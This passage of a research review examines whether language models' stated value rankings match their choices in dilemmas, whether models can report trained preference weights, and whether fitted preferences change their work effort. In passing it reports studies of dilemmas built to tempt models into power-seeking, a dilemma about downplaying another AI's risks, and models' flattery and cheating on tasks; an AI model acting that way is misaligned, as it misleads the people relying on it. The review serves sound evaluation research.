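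The models probably understood the words for the values. When the researchers added a definition of each value to the abstract questions, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.976 for GPT-4o and 0.991 for Claude, and their correlations with the rankings from the dilemmas stayed negative (−0.118 and −0.279).

Chiu and colleagues also found the dilemma rankings more consistent than the abstract ones. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. For Claude, alpha was 0.762 across the five most common settings of the dilemmas, such as healthcare and education, and 0.550 across the five phrasings of the abstract question. For GPT-4o the figures were 0.692 and 0.629. The two figures for each model are not fully comparable, since the first reflects a change of subject and the second a change of wording.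 The second figures do show that a model's abstract ranking depends a good deal on which synonym for "important" the researcher picks.

#### Equal ranks, unequal gaps

Chiu and colleagues published Elo ratings for 28 models, which contain more information than the ranks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B both rank Privacy highest and Creativity lowest, but the gap is 315 points for Claude and 173 for Llama. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would choose Privacy over Creativity about 86% of the time and Llama about 73%.

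Like the ratings on the AI Values Dashboard, these gaps are not exchange rates. Suppose privacy and creativity had defined units, and every dilemma traded one unit of privacy against one of creativity. In the logistic model used for the park benches, the odds of siding with Privacy would be $r^b$, where r is the rate and b is the steepness of the curve. Claude's odds of about 6.1 to 1 would imply a rate of 3.4 units of creativity per unit of privacy if b is 1.5, and about 38 if b is 0.5. The dilemmas can't be used to estimate b because they never vary the quantities.

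### What counts as a win for Privacy

Chiu and colleagues describe one dilemma as a conflict between Privacy and Care. An AI system that grades creative writing finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay, but its instructions cover only technique. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 reported it to a human, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. Someone who says in the abstract that Care matters more than Privacy is probably not thinking of a case like this.

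Often several values support each action, and sometimes the same value supports both. In another dilemma, an AI must decide whether to play down the risks of a second AI that provides healthcare to vulnerable people. Care and Protection support playing down the risks, while Protection, Professionalism and Truthfulness support reporting them accurately. If a model reports the risks, its choice counts as a win for Truthfulness over Protection and for Protection over Care, though the choice may have been based only on which action would hurt fewer people.

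A more serious problem is that the researchers built the dilemmas to tempt models into risky behaviour, and some values appear mostly on the risky side. Actions labelled Creativity were 2.89 times as likely to involve power-seeking as actions without that label, while the ratio for Truthfulness was 0.22. A model that avoided the riskier action in every dilemma would therefore get a high rating for Truthfulness and a low one for Creativity without weighing either value. This could also be why the rankings barely changed with reasoning effort, and changed little with model size in most families.

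The rankings also depend on who is affected. Across ten models, Privacy ranked 5.9 places higher on average when the value concerned a human than when it concerned another AI, and Truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower. A single rank for Privacy averages over these cases, so it depends on how often each appears in the dataset.

### Letting models answer "it depends"

Chiu and colleagues compared the two rankings for only two models, a limitation that Nottingham, a co-author of *Mind the Gap*, pointed out in a blog post. *Mind the Gap*, the later study, covers 24 models. In some versions the model had to pick a side, and in others it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends.

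With forced choice in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely between models. It rose markedly when models could answer the abstract questions neutrally but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. In this format, the rankings also agreed more closely in more capable models (a correlation of 0.58 across the 16 models with a published capability score). There was no such relation when both the questions and the dilemmas used forced choice.

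The likely reason is that forced answers to "Respect or Care?" are close to guesses when a model has no view. The researchers ranked values by the share of comparisons each one won, so every guess affects both values' rankings. They left neutral answers out of the count, which removes most of these guesses. The questions that allowed neutral answers also described the two values as conflicting, which Chiu and colleagues' phrasings mostly did not, so some of the improvement may come from the wording.

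Leaving out neutral answers can leave few comparisons for ranking the values, though. Between 48% and 100% of the answers to the abstract questions were neutral, depending on the model. A full set has 1,200 of these questions, so a model that is neutral 95% of the time leaves 60 decided comparisons, an average of 7.5 for each value. If Learning wins its only decided comparison, against Creativity, it has a perfect record and ranks first.

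When the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some models, such as the 8-billion-parameter versions of Ministral, were neutral in nearly every dilemma. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model that was neutral 98% of the time would have made a choice in only 60 of the 3,000 dilemmas. A ranking from so few choices is mostly chance, so the fall doesn't mean that the models' choices contradicted their stated values.

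The neutral answers deserve more attention than they get here. In the dispute over lives in different countries, adding a neutral option made GPT-4o's apparent favouritism disappear, but the meaning of "indifferent" depended on the numbers in the question. Questions about abstract values contain no numbers, so "it depends" is the correct answer for anyone who has an exchange rate. For example, someone who would accept an hour's delay to keep an address private, but not a week's, can't say whether privacy or speed comes first.

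In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish indifference from conflict, either of which can lie behind a neutral answer. A person may be indifferent between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag from a runaway trolley, but conflicted between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers. In the paper's simulations, a system that learned a person's preferences from choices needed considerably fewer questions when the person could report being undecided. This suggests using neutral answers as data rather than discarding them, though the simulations concern people's preferences over decision rules, not language models.

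### Showing a model its own ranking

If a model has a ranking but fails to apply it, reminding it of the ranking should help. *Mind the Gap* tested this by putting each model's stated ranking into its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The prompt also included instructions to find the highest-ranked value behind each action and choose the action whose top value ranked higher.

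A few small models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, improved modestly. Many got worse, and the Claude models did so consistently.

In an earlier paper, *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2025) had models respond to conflicts between values. They found that putting a detailed ordering in the system prompt improved agreement with a target ranking by 14%. According to *Mind the Gap*, the gain was about 23% for a set of three values but only about 4% for a set of six. A high score is also easier to reach with three values, because they have only six possible orders.

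Getting a model to prioritize a single value is easier still. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat one value as their supreme principle. The chosen value ranked first in all 20 combinations of model and value, even when it was Power, which both models normally ranked ninth or tenth. So these models can act on a stated priority when it is simple enough.

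The failure with sixteen values is weak evidence that models can't follow their own priorities, because the instruction was strange. Under a strict order, the smallest concern for the first value outweighs any amount of the second. This is an infinite exchange rate, which almost nobody holds. If privacy ranked above life, a model that allowed a trivial breach of privacy to save a life would count as disobedient. Even perfect obedience would not produce a correlation of 1, because every value behind the chosen action is credited with a win, including low-ranked values that didn't affect the decision.

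### Small changes of context

Gu and colleagues asked models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and followed them with short scenarios that changed one detail at a time. The probability of following a principle shifted between the general question and the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It shifted by the full 100 points for GPT-4.1 on one question about risk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions despite the instruction to pick a side, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

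One flip came from GPT-4.1, which agreed that employees should earn according to their contribution. When a colleague who had contributed 5% less asked for an equal bonus, it attributed the request to a wish for more money, but when it was itself the employee who had contributed less, it chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure.

Other mismatches between general answers and specific choices aren't contradictions, because a view about people in general doesn't commit anyone to a view about one person's choice. For example, GPT-4.1 said that "people" put physical attractiveness above financial success in choosing partners, but when told that it was Kate, an attractive woman earning $80,000 a year, it picked the better-paid man. Nottingham also objects to this set-up because it has the model play a human character.

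The average shift also depends on which scenarios the researchers wrote. If half of the scenarios offered five lives for one and half offered five for two, the person who requires at least three lives saved for each one lost would show a shift of 50 points. That is more than either model's average, even though the person's exchange rate stayed the same.

Gu and colleagues also report Kullback-Leibler divergence, which was 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. They take the higher figure as a sign of deeper change in the model's reasoning, but it may simply mean that GPT-4.1 answered the general questions more uniformly. The divergence is much larger for a shift away from near-certainty than for an equal shift in the middle of the scale. A fall from 95% to 65% gives 0.43, while a fall from 65% to 35% gives 0.19.

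#### Different dilemmas, different rankings

Newer models show the same sensitivity, and their values often shift in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a standard questionnaire in which respondents rate how closely a described person resembles them. They then posed dilemmas built on the same ten values and had GPT-4o score the responses. All ten models gave Benevolence and Tradition more priority in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire, and nine gave Power and Conformity less, a pattern that random error would not produce.

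The researchers also told the models that delay would cause a systemic failure and that compromise was not allowed. Under this pressure, Security rose in all ten models, and Tradition, which had gained in the ordinary dilemmas, fell in nine. A stated ranking that matched the models' choices in one set of dilemmas would therefore not have matched their choices in the other.

Liu, Ghate and colleagues found a comparable shift when they changed only how the model could respond. Models gave less support to "protective" values, such as harmlessness, and more to "personal" ones, such as user autonomy, when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list of options. Since chatbots mostly give people free text, the ranking from written answers is probably more useful.

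### Do the choices fit any ranking?

An Elo calculation always produces a ranking, even if the choices have no consistent order. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested directly for a consistent order. They showed five models pairs of short stories, each describing the violation of a moral principle such as fairness, loyalty or sanctity, and asked which was morally worse. The stories came in six groups of differing severity, and each pair was shown in both orders, which made 12 sets of comparisons per model and 60 in all.

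A ranking must be transitive, so a model that judges harm worse than sacrilege, and sacrilege worse than disloyalty, must also judge harm worse than disloyalty. In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking agreed with the model's more likely answer in every pair. The model gave that answer at least 90% of the time in only 8 sets, and GPT-5.2 accounted for 6 of those. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the places where it failed, in 26 of 30 cases.

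Averaging all the results gave four of the five models a clean ranking, with physical harm first and disloyalty last, similar to people's ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking did not match the ranking from any single set.

| Share of choices | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm worse than sacrilege | 80% | 48% | 64% |
| Sacrilege worse than disloyalty | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
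| Harm worse than disloyalty | 45% | 90% | 67.5% |

In set 1, the model ranks harm above sacrilege, sacrilege above disloyalty, and disloyalty above harm, so its preferences form a cycle. In set 2, the cycle runs in the opposite direction. Averaging the sets gives a consistent ranking of harm, then sacrilege, then disloyalty, but the model doesn't follow that order in either set.

Some of this averaging is harmless, since pooling the two orders is the normal way to correct for a model's bias towards one position. Pooling stories with different content is riskier, and the Elo ratings do this across 3,000 dilemmas. Wasson and colleagues tested models that answered without reasoning first, so models that reason may make more orderly choices.

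### Broken norms or different questions

A gap between the two rankings might mean that models endorse norms they don't follow. It might also mean that abstract questions and concrete dilemmas measure different things.

The Privacy result is poor evidence that models break the norms they state. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked Privacy low in the abstract but favored it in dilemmas, the opposite of what we would expect from a model that professed flattering principles and ignored them. Chiu and colleagues suggest that developers pay special attention to privacy, partly because breaches are illegal in many countries. Training with that emphasis could teach a model to protect personal data in specific situations without teaching it to say that privacy is more important than justice.

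People show a similar gap. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 Americans a values questionnaire and a set of multiple-choice questions based on requests for advice on Reddit. The questionnaire scores correlated with the choices at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values, that difference is too small to matter. When asked which action expressed a given value, four of the models picked the right one 89% of the time, so the models' gap is not simply a failure to see the connection.

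Those data also suggest why choices are weaker evidence of values than they seem. The ten models' choices correlated with each other at 0.99 or higher, and with the average person's at 0.99. Companies in two countries are unlikely to have given their models identical values. More likely, all ten models picked sensible advice, and an action written to express Benevolence is usually better advice than one written to express Power.

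The strongest evidence for broken norms comes from studies that keep more of the situation the same. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) asked six models whether they agreed with a value for a given country and topic, then had them choose an action in the same setting. One model disagreed with valuing social power in health matters in Nigeria, then picked the action that expressed it. The researchers found substantial gaps like this across 12 cultures and 11 topics. A change of subject can't explain these gaps, although a statement about a value still leaves out how much is at stake in the action.

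On current evidence, the difference between the abstract questions and the dilemmas probably explains most of the low correlations between the two rankings. The gap between them varies with the answer format, the choice of dilemmas and the people affected, all of which can change while a model's exchange rates stay the same. To test whether a model breaks its own stated norm, a researcher would have to put the same stakes into both questions. For instance, the researcher could ask how many hours of delay would justify exposing one patient's record, then offer choices with delays shorter and longer than the model's answer.

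## Whether models can report the weights behind their choices

A model's stated weights can match its choices even if the model has no knowledge of how it chooses. A chatbot that picks the larger of two flats will probably also report that size matters to it, but both answers could come from general knowledge that people like large flats. For a cleaner test, researchers train a model to choose by randomly drawn preferences, which it can't infer from common sense, and then ask it to report them. Models do much better than chance on this test, but their reports are still a poor source of exchange rates.

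### Preferences drawn at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*. They made up 100 agents who each faced one kind of decision, such as Macbeth, who chose between condos. An agent's two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The agent preferred the option with the higher weighted sum.

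The researchers fine-tuned the models (continued their training on new examples) with 50 of each agent's choices, 5,000 in all. The weights never appeared in the examples. To check what the models had learned, they asked for 50 new choices per agent and fitted weights with a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\frac{a_i-b_i}{R_i}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two options' values on attribute $i$, and $R_i$ is the range of that attribute. The fitted weights correlated with the randomly drawn ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

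In separate conversations, the models then saw a pair of options and had to state, from −100 to 100, "how heavily you believe you weighted each of the five dimensions", without naming their choice. This question was about the weights the model used, whereas the clinical prompts asked what the costs should be. The researchers averaged ten reports per agent. Because no conversation contained both a choice and a report, the models couldn't infer their weights from their earlier choices.

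The table gives the correlation between reported and fitted weights.

| Whose reports, and on which weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, on the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Model trained on choices, on weights it was never trained in | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Model also trained on accurate reports, on weights it was never trained in | 0.71 | 0.70 |

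The first row shows that common sense barely helped. For the third row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights of half the agents, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The last two rows cover 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The models chose by their own idea of what each character would like. Common sense could produce both these choices and the reported weights, so the starting figures of 0.46 and 0.40 are weak evidence of self-knowledge.

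The rise in the correlation to about 0.70 might reflect models learning a sign convention. Suppose an agent strongly dislikes noise. Asked "how heavily" it weighed noise, a model could answer 80, because noise mattered a lot, or −80, because more noise made an option worse. Only the second answer matches the sign of the weight fitted by the regression. Training on examples of correct reports would teach a model which convention to follow, and the correlation would rise even if the model had no better access to its weights than before. Counting how often reported and fitted weights had opposite signs before and after the training would show how much of the gain came from this.

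### From weights to exchange rates

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for 29% (0.54²) of the variation in the fitted weights. Part of the shortfall is noise in the fit, since 50 choices can't pin down five weights exactly. If the models had learned the drawn weights perfectly, the 0.84 correlation would reflect only that noise, and the reports' correlation with GPT-4o's actual weights would be 0.54/0.84, or 0.64. Even with this largest possible correction for noise in the fit, the reports would account for only 41% of the variation.

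An exchange rate needs two weights, so it picks up the errors of both. If the regression gives weights $w_x$ and $w_y$ for two attributes, the amount of $y$ that is worth one unit of $x$ is, leaving out the sign,

$$\frac{w_x/R_x}{w_y/R_y}$$

In an invented example, commutes vary by up to 60 minutes and rents by up to £600 a month, and a model's choices imply a weight of −60 for each attribute. The exchange rate is therefore (60/60)/(60/600), or £10 of monthly rent per minute of commute. When asked for its weights, the model reports −80 for the commute and −40 for the rent. Each reported weight is off by only 20 points on a 200-point scale, but together they give a rate of £20 per minute, twice the rate implied by the model's choices. If the model had reported −40 for both, each weight would still have been off by 20 points, but the rate would have been correct.

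The correlation between reported and actual weights is a poor guide to exchange rates. It also combines accuracy about a weight's direction with accuracy about its size. A model could get every direction right but give no information about size, by reporting 50 for everything an agent likes and −50 for everything the agent dislikes. If the actual weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, these reports would correlate with them at 0.87, or at about 0.73 with weights fitted as noisily as GPT-4o's may have been. GPT-4o reached 0.74 after training on reports. But the hypothetical model's reports would be useless for trade-offs, because they imply the same rate for every pair of attributes once the ranges are equalised.

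A second model could reach a correlation of 0.74 by reporting each weight with a random error that follows a bell curve. Its reports would contain some information about the sizes of the weights, but they would give the wrong direction for about one weight in five and at least one wrong direction in about 37% of pairs. Plunkett and colleagues' correlations can't distinguish these two models. A better measure would be the log ratio of the exchange rate computed from the reports to the one computed from the choices, for pairs of attributes whose directions the model reported correctly.

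### Naming the attribute that decided

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B without training any preferences into them. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that had mattered most. Attribute weights fitted to one set of choices predicted 80% of the choices in a new set, but the models named the attribute that contributed most, according to the fit, only 61% of the time.

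Even 61% makes the models look more accurate than they are, because the 25% expected from a blind guess among four attributes is too low a baseline. Anyone explaining a choice will name an attribute on which the chosen option is better, and there are often only one or two of these. If the researchers drew the levels evenly, someone who saw the choice and named one of its advantages at random would match the fit roughly half the time.

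Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the contributions were closest, the named attribute differed from the fitted one 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter with the clearest leader. But when the two differed, the fitted attribute was the better guide to the model's choice. In 314 such cases, researchers removed one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the fitted attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36%.

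Reasoning before answering improved the match on all three subjects for both GPT models and Qwen, and worsened it on all three for Ministral, whose reasoning version is a separately trained model. GPT-5-mini did best, reaching 85% on policies. Naming the decisive attribute is easier than stating a rate, though, because someone can know that safety decided a choice between drugs without knowing how much effectiveness they would give up for it.

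### How well people do

People can report the weights behind their choices better than psychologists used to think. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, described by nine attributes. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The correlation between each person's ratings and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes. It averaged 0.57 for films, where participants later had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

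About half of the people in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the average correlations were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Most earlier studies found lower accuracy. Morris and colleagues think the older methods partly explain this, because they assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up, which only 40% of these participants did. The researchers also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of only 0.44.

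To test whether people simply infer their weights from watching themselves choose, Morris and colleagues showed all of each participant's choices to another person, who tried to state the participant's weights and earned more money for greater accuracy. These observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, clearly worse than the participants themselves. This suggests that people know something about their weights beyond what their choices reveal.

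Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models' correlations of 0.74 and 0.75 with the human correlation of about 0.80. The tasks are too different for this comparison to be informative. People reported real preferences, which an outsider can partly guess, right after making their choices. The models had the harder task of reporting arbitrary preferences in a new conversation. The human correlation is also an average of correlations calculated for each person across nine weights, while the models' correlations pool 500 weights from 100 agents.

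Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) developed a similar test for people in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*. *Worth the Weight* gave it to language models and 436 people, and concluded that modern models know their decision weights accurately. But testing preferences a model already has can't separate self-knowledge from common sense, which is the reason to draw the weights at random.

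Unlike people, models don't seem to predict their own behaviour better than an observer can, at least for broader habits such as flattery or cheating on tasks. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their measured behaviour on nine tests. A model's self-description had an average correlation of 0.04 with its behaviour, while the average of other models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.10. When models were given a record of their own past behaviour, the correlation for their self-predictions rose to 0.19, but an analyst with the same record reached 0.28.

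### Self-knowledge or a stored fact

A model may report random weights accurately without drawing on the process that makes its choices. In Plunkett and colleagues' test, the weights belong to characters that the model plays. While learning to choose as Macbeth, the model may also have stored something like the sentence "Macbeth likes low ceilings", as it might after reading a novel about him. It would then report the stored fact, while its choices came from another part of the network. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility and don't claim to have shown introspection.

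Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, gave the name "causal bypassing" to cases where training makes a report accurate without making it depend on the thing it describes. For example, if a model had stored the fact that Macbeth prefers low ceilings, and later training led it to pick high ones for him, a report drawn from that fact would still favour low ones. This matters for exchange rates because fitted rates shift with the task, as they did in Trhlik and colleagues' experiments, so a stored figure can be right for at most one of those tasks.

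In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. The model's report must depend on internal states that an outsider couldn't infer from the prompt, and it must come from a representation of those states, not just from the ordinary processing that produces the answer. They call Plunkett and colleagues' experiment the "most carefully controlled positive result" in the literature. In their view, it does well on the first condition because of its random weights and separate conversations, but doesn't settle whether the second is met.

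Even the first condition holds only for an outsider who sees a single conversation, because anyone who can question the model 50 times can fit the weights, as the researchers did. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) would require a self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. That is close to what a user needs, since a stated exchange rate is worth asking for if it saves the user from putting dozens of choices to the model, whether or not it counts as introspection.

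One way around causal bypassing is to change a model's internal state directly instead of through training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, to a model's internal state and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models and added a condition in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept. The models that had detected injections often classed these prompts as injections too, so they may have been reacting to anything unusual. An equivalent test for exchange rates would change a model's internal weight on rent and check whether its stated rate moved with its choices.

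#### Where the preferences are stored

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, came closer to such a test by repeating the experiment with random preferences on open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Qwen3 models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose correctly, and the weights fitted to their choices had a correlation of about 0.9 with the randomly drawn ones. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, which the researchers can't fully explain.

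In a tuned version of the largest model, reports became accurate long after choices did. At step 1,000 of training, the weights fitted to the model's choices correlated with the drawn weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had trained the model only on choices. Google's Gemma-4 showed no such delay, but again only the large version, with 31 billion parameters, learned to report accurately. It did so only under some training settings.

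A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 64 of them in the largest Qwen3. The researchers found that the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier between the two checkpoints. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the parts of the network that put information into words can use only what earlier layers supply. They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which hadn't learned to report accurately. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports markedly better, while training only the later layers gave reports with a correlation of zero or below.

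The researchers also trained 32 pairs of models on one new character each. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means identical. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 mattered most for both tasks. In the others, layer 38 mattered most for reporting and layer 49 mattered most for choosing.

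This is the best evidence so far against the idea that models store accurate reports as facts entirely separate from the preferences behind their choices. If choices and reports draw on the same stored preferences, changing those preferences should alter both. The evidence is stronger for groups than for individual models, because the two groups' similarity scores overlapped. Some models that reported accurately had low scores, and Atkinson and colleagues accept that these models may do so through a separate mechanism. Across 100 characters within a single model, similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.20.

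Whether models meet Singh and colleagues' second condition also remains open, because a model could look up "Macbeth, low ceilings" both when choosing and when reporting, without representing its own decision. This matters little to someone who only wants an accurate exchange rate, as long as both lookups retrieve the same stored preference.

### Training a model to report better

Atkinson and colleagues' results suggest that training for longer on choices, or restricting the training to earlier layers, can narrow the gap without showing a model any correct reports. Both methods apply to preferences that a developer is training into a model. For preferences the model already has, a developer can train the reports or let the model reason first. The largest Qwen3 gave fairly accurate reports throughout its training when it could reason first, even during the period when its immediate answers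 were poor. A model that reasons can, for instance, imagine a few choices and consider what decided them before it names any weights.

Training models on correct reports, as Plunkett and colleagues did, risks causal bypassing, in which a model learns to give the right answer without using the internal state it is describing. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, using quantities simpler than preferences, such as the activity of a single artificial neuron. They trained small models to state the neuron's value, then overwrote it while the model was running. The models had stated natural values accurately, but in many cases, especially for neurons in later layers, their answers didn't follow the overwritten values. They had apparently learned to predict the value from other clues in the text.

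Including overwritten values in the training fixed most of this. It also made the reports of natural values more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of training, so each new one needed its own examples. If preferences behave the same way, a developer should vary a model's weights during training and reward only reports that match the changes. With fixed preferences, like those of the 100 agents, the model can memorise the answers.

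*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested a coarser kind of report: whether models could tell if a user's suggestion had influenced their answer. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, so that guessing scores 0.50. Training with counterfactuals (cases that differ in the factor under study) raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86 without a clear loss in the accuracy of its answers. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained models to report habits they had learned, but left open for future work whether these reports are introspection in the strict sense.

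These results cover newer models than GPT-4o but leave out the most relevant test, of whether a frontier model can report random weights it was trained to use. The tests with random weights have used only open models of up to about 30 billion parameters, and the tests on frontier models ask about influences or habits, not quantities. Developers could run the missing test, since they can fine-tune their own strongest models.

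To train a model to report its weights accurately, a developer must first estimate the weights behind its choices, which already gives the exchange rates for those decisions. The training is therefore useful only if it improves reports in areas that nobody has measured. The most direct sign that it can is the rise in correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 that Plunkett and colleagues found on new agents, but those agents still chose between two options with five numerical attributes, as in the training. To test this for exchange rates, researchers could train a model to report its weights for flats and hotels, test it on a different kind of trade-off, such as delays against privacy, and score the ratios of the reported weights instead of their correlation.

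## Whether rates from hypothetical choices predict what models do

Training a model to report the weights behind its choices is worthwhile only if those choices show how it behaves elsewhere. Nearly all of the choices are hypothetical, so whether they do needs testing. Researchers who say that fitted values "predict" behaviour may mean that the values predict further choices of the same kind, as a person's answers to half of a questionnaire predict their answers to the other half, or that they predict conduct, such as how well a model does a job or what advice it gives. The evidence for the first claim is strong. For the second, it is good when the model's answer itself decides who benefits, but weak when a preference could show only in the quality of the work.

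### More choices of the same kind

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested both claims on the same seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. For the first claim they used Mazeika and colleagues' method. The models made forced choices between outcomes in four domains: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals, and government policies such as a border wall or a larger child tax credit. Each domain had 136 to 168 outcomes. The researchers held out 5% of the possible pairs, fitted a Thurstonian model to choices from the rest, and tested its predictions on the held-out pairs. Across the 28 combinations of model and domain, the predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average and never less than 88.9%.

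So the choices follow a consistent order. But a figure like 94% is weak evidence about exchange rates, because most of the pairs are easy to predict even with the wrong rate. In the religion domain, the options ranged from saving one person to saving 1,000. Suppose a model always treats three people of one religion as worth one of another, and a researcher draws both group sizes evenly on a log scale between 1 and 1,000. A rule that counts everyone equally is wrong only when the group from the first religion is larger, but less than three times as large, so it predicts 85% of the choices. If the true rate is 1.5, the same rule predicts 94%.

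Accuracy was highest for religions, at 98.6%. It was still 92.1% for policies, which have no quantities, so the consistency doesn't come only from comparing quantities. But all the held-out pairs used the same wording as the fitted pairs, and outcomes already used in the fit. When Trhlik and colleagues put identical choices inside different writing tasks, the typical exchange rate differed by a factor of about 2.5 between the extremes, so even this first kind of prediction may not hold in a different setting.

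#### Answers in the model's own words

To avoid the A/B format, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which single painting they would save from a burning museum, and checked whether the answer was the one with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave the highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. The researchers conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, even in realistic situations where they can answer freely.

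The test counts against the explanation that the utilities describe only a habit of picking letters. But naming a painting to save is still a hypothetical choice, so the objection that Wang and colleagues raise against hypothetical scenarios applies as much to a free-form sentence as to a single letter. The two formats could also agree because a model that has read a great deal about one famous painting favours it in both, without using anything like a utility. The 60% is hard to judge without the number of candidates, since it would be impressive with twenty paintings and weak with two.

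### Offering a model what it prefers

To test the second claim, Zhou and Ackerman told each model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. They paired prompts that asked for the same work and differed only in the outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own fitted ranking in a domain and the other from the bottom third. For example, one prompt might offer saving 1,000 Christians and the other saving one Hindu.

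The models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese into English. A panel of three other models, which did not see the prizes, then compared the two entries in both orders and could declare a tie. If preferences worked as incentives, the entry written for the better prize should have won well over half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

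The researchers ran several other comparisons on the same tasks to check that better work was possible and that the judges could recognise it. The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons that the first-named version won.

| What differed between the prompts | Essays | Abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize v. low-ranked prize | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
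| High-ranked prize v. care at a children's hospital | 45.3 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 49.0 | 48.6 |
| Plea for maximum effort v. none | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| "World-class" writer v. "skilled" writer | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Harmful prize v. no prize | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

The better prize won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. It had no clear advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort had one in 25. The panel declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between prizes. The plea lengthened essays by an average of 17 words, compared with 0.3 words for the better prize. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing gave the better prize a clear advantage. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with no prize.

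That interval is still consistent with an effect of two or three percentage points, which would be small compared with the effect of asking the model to try hard.

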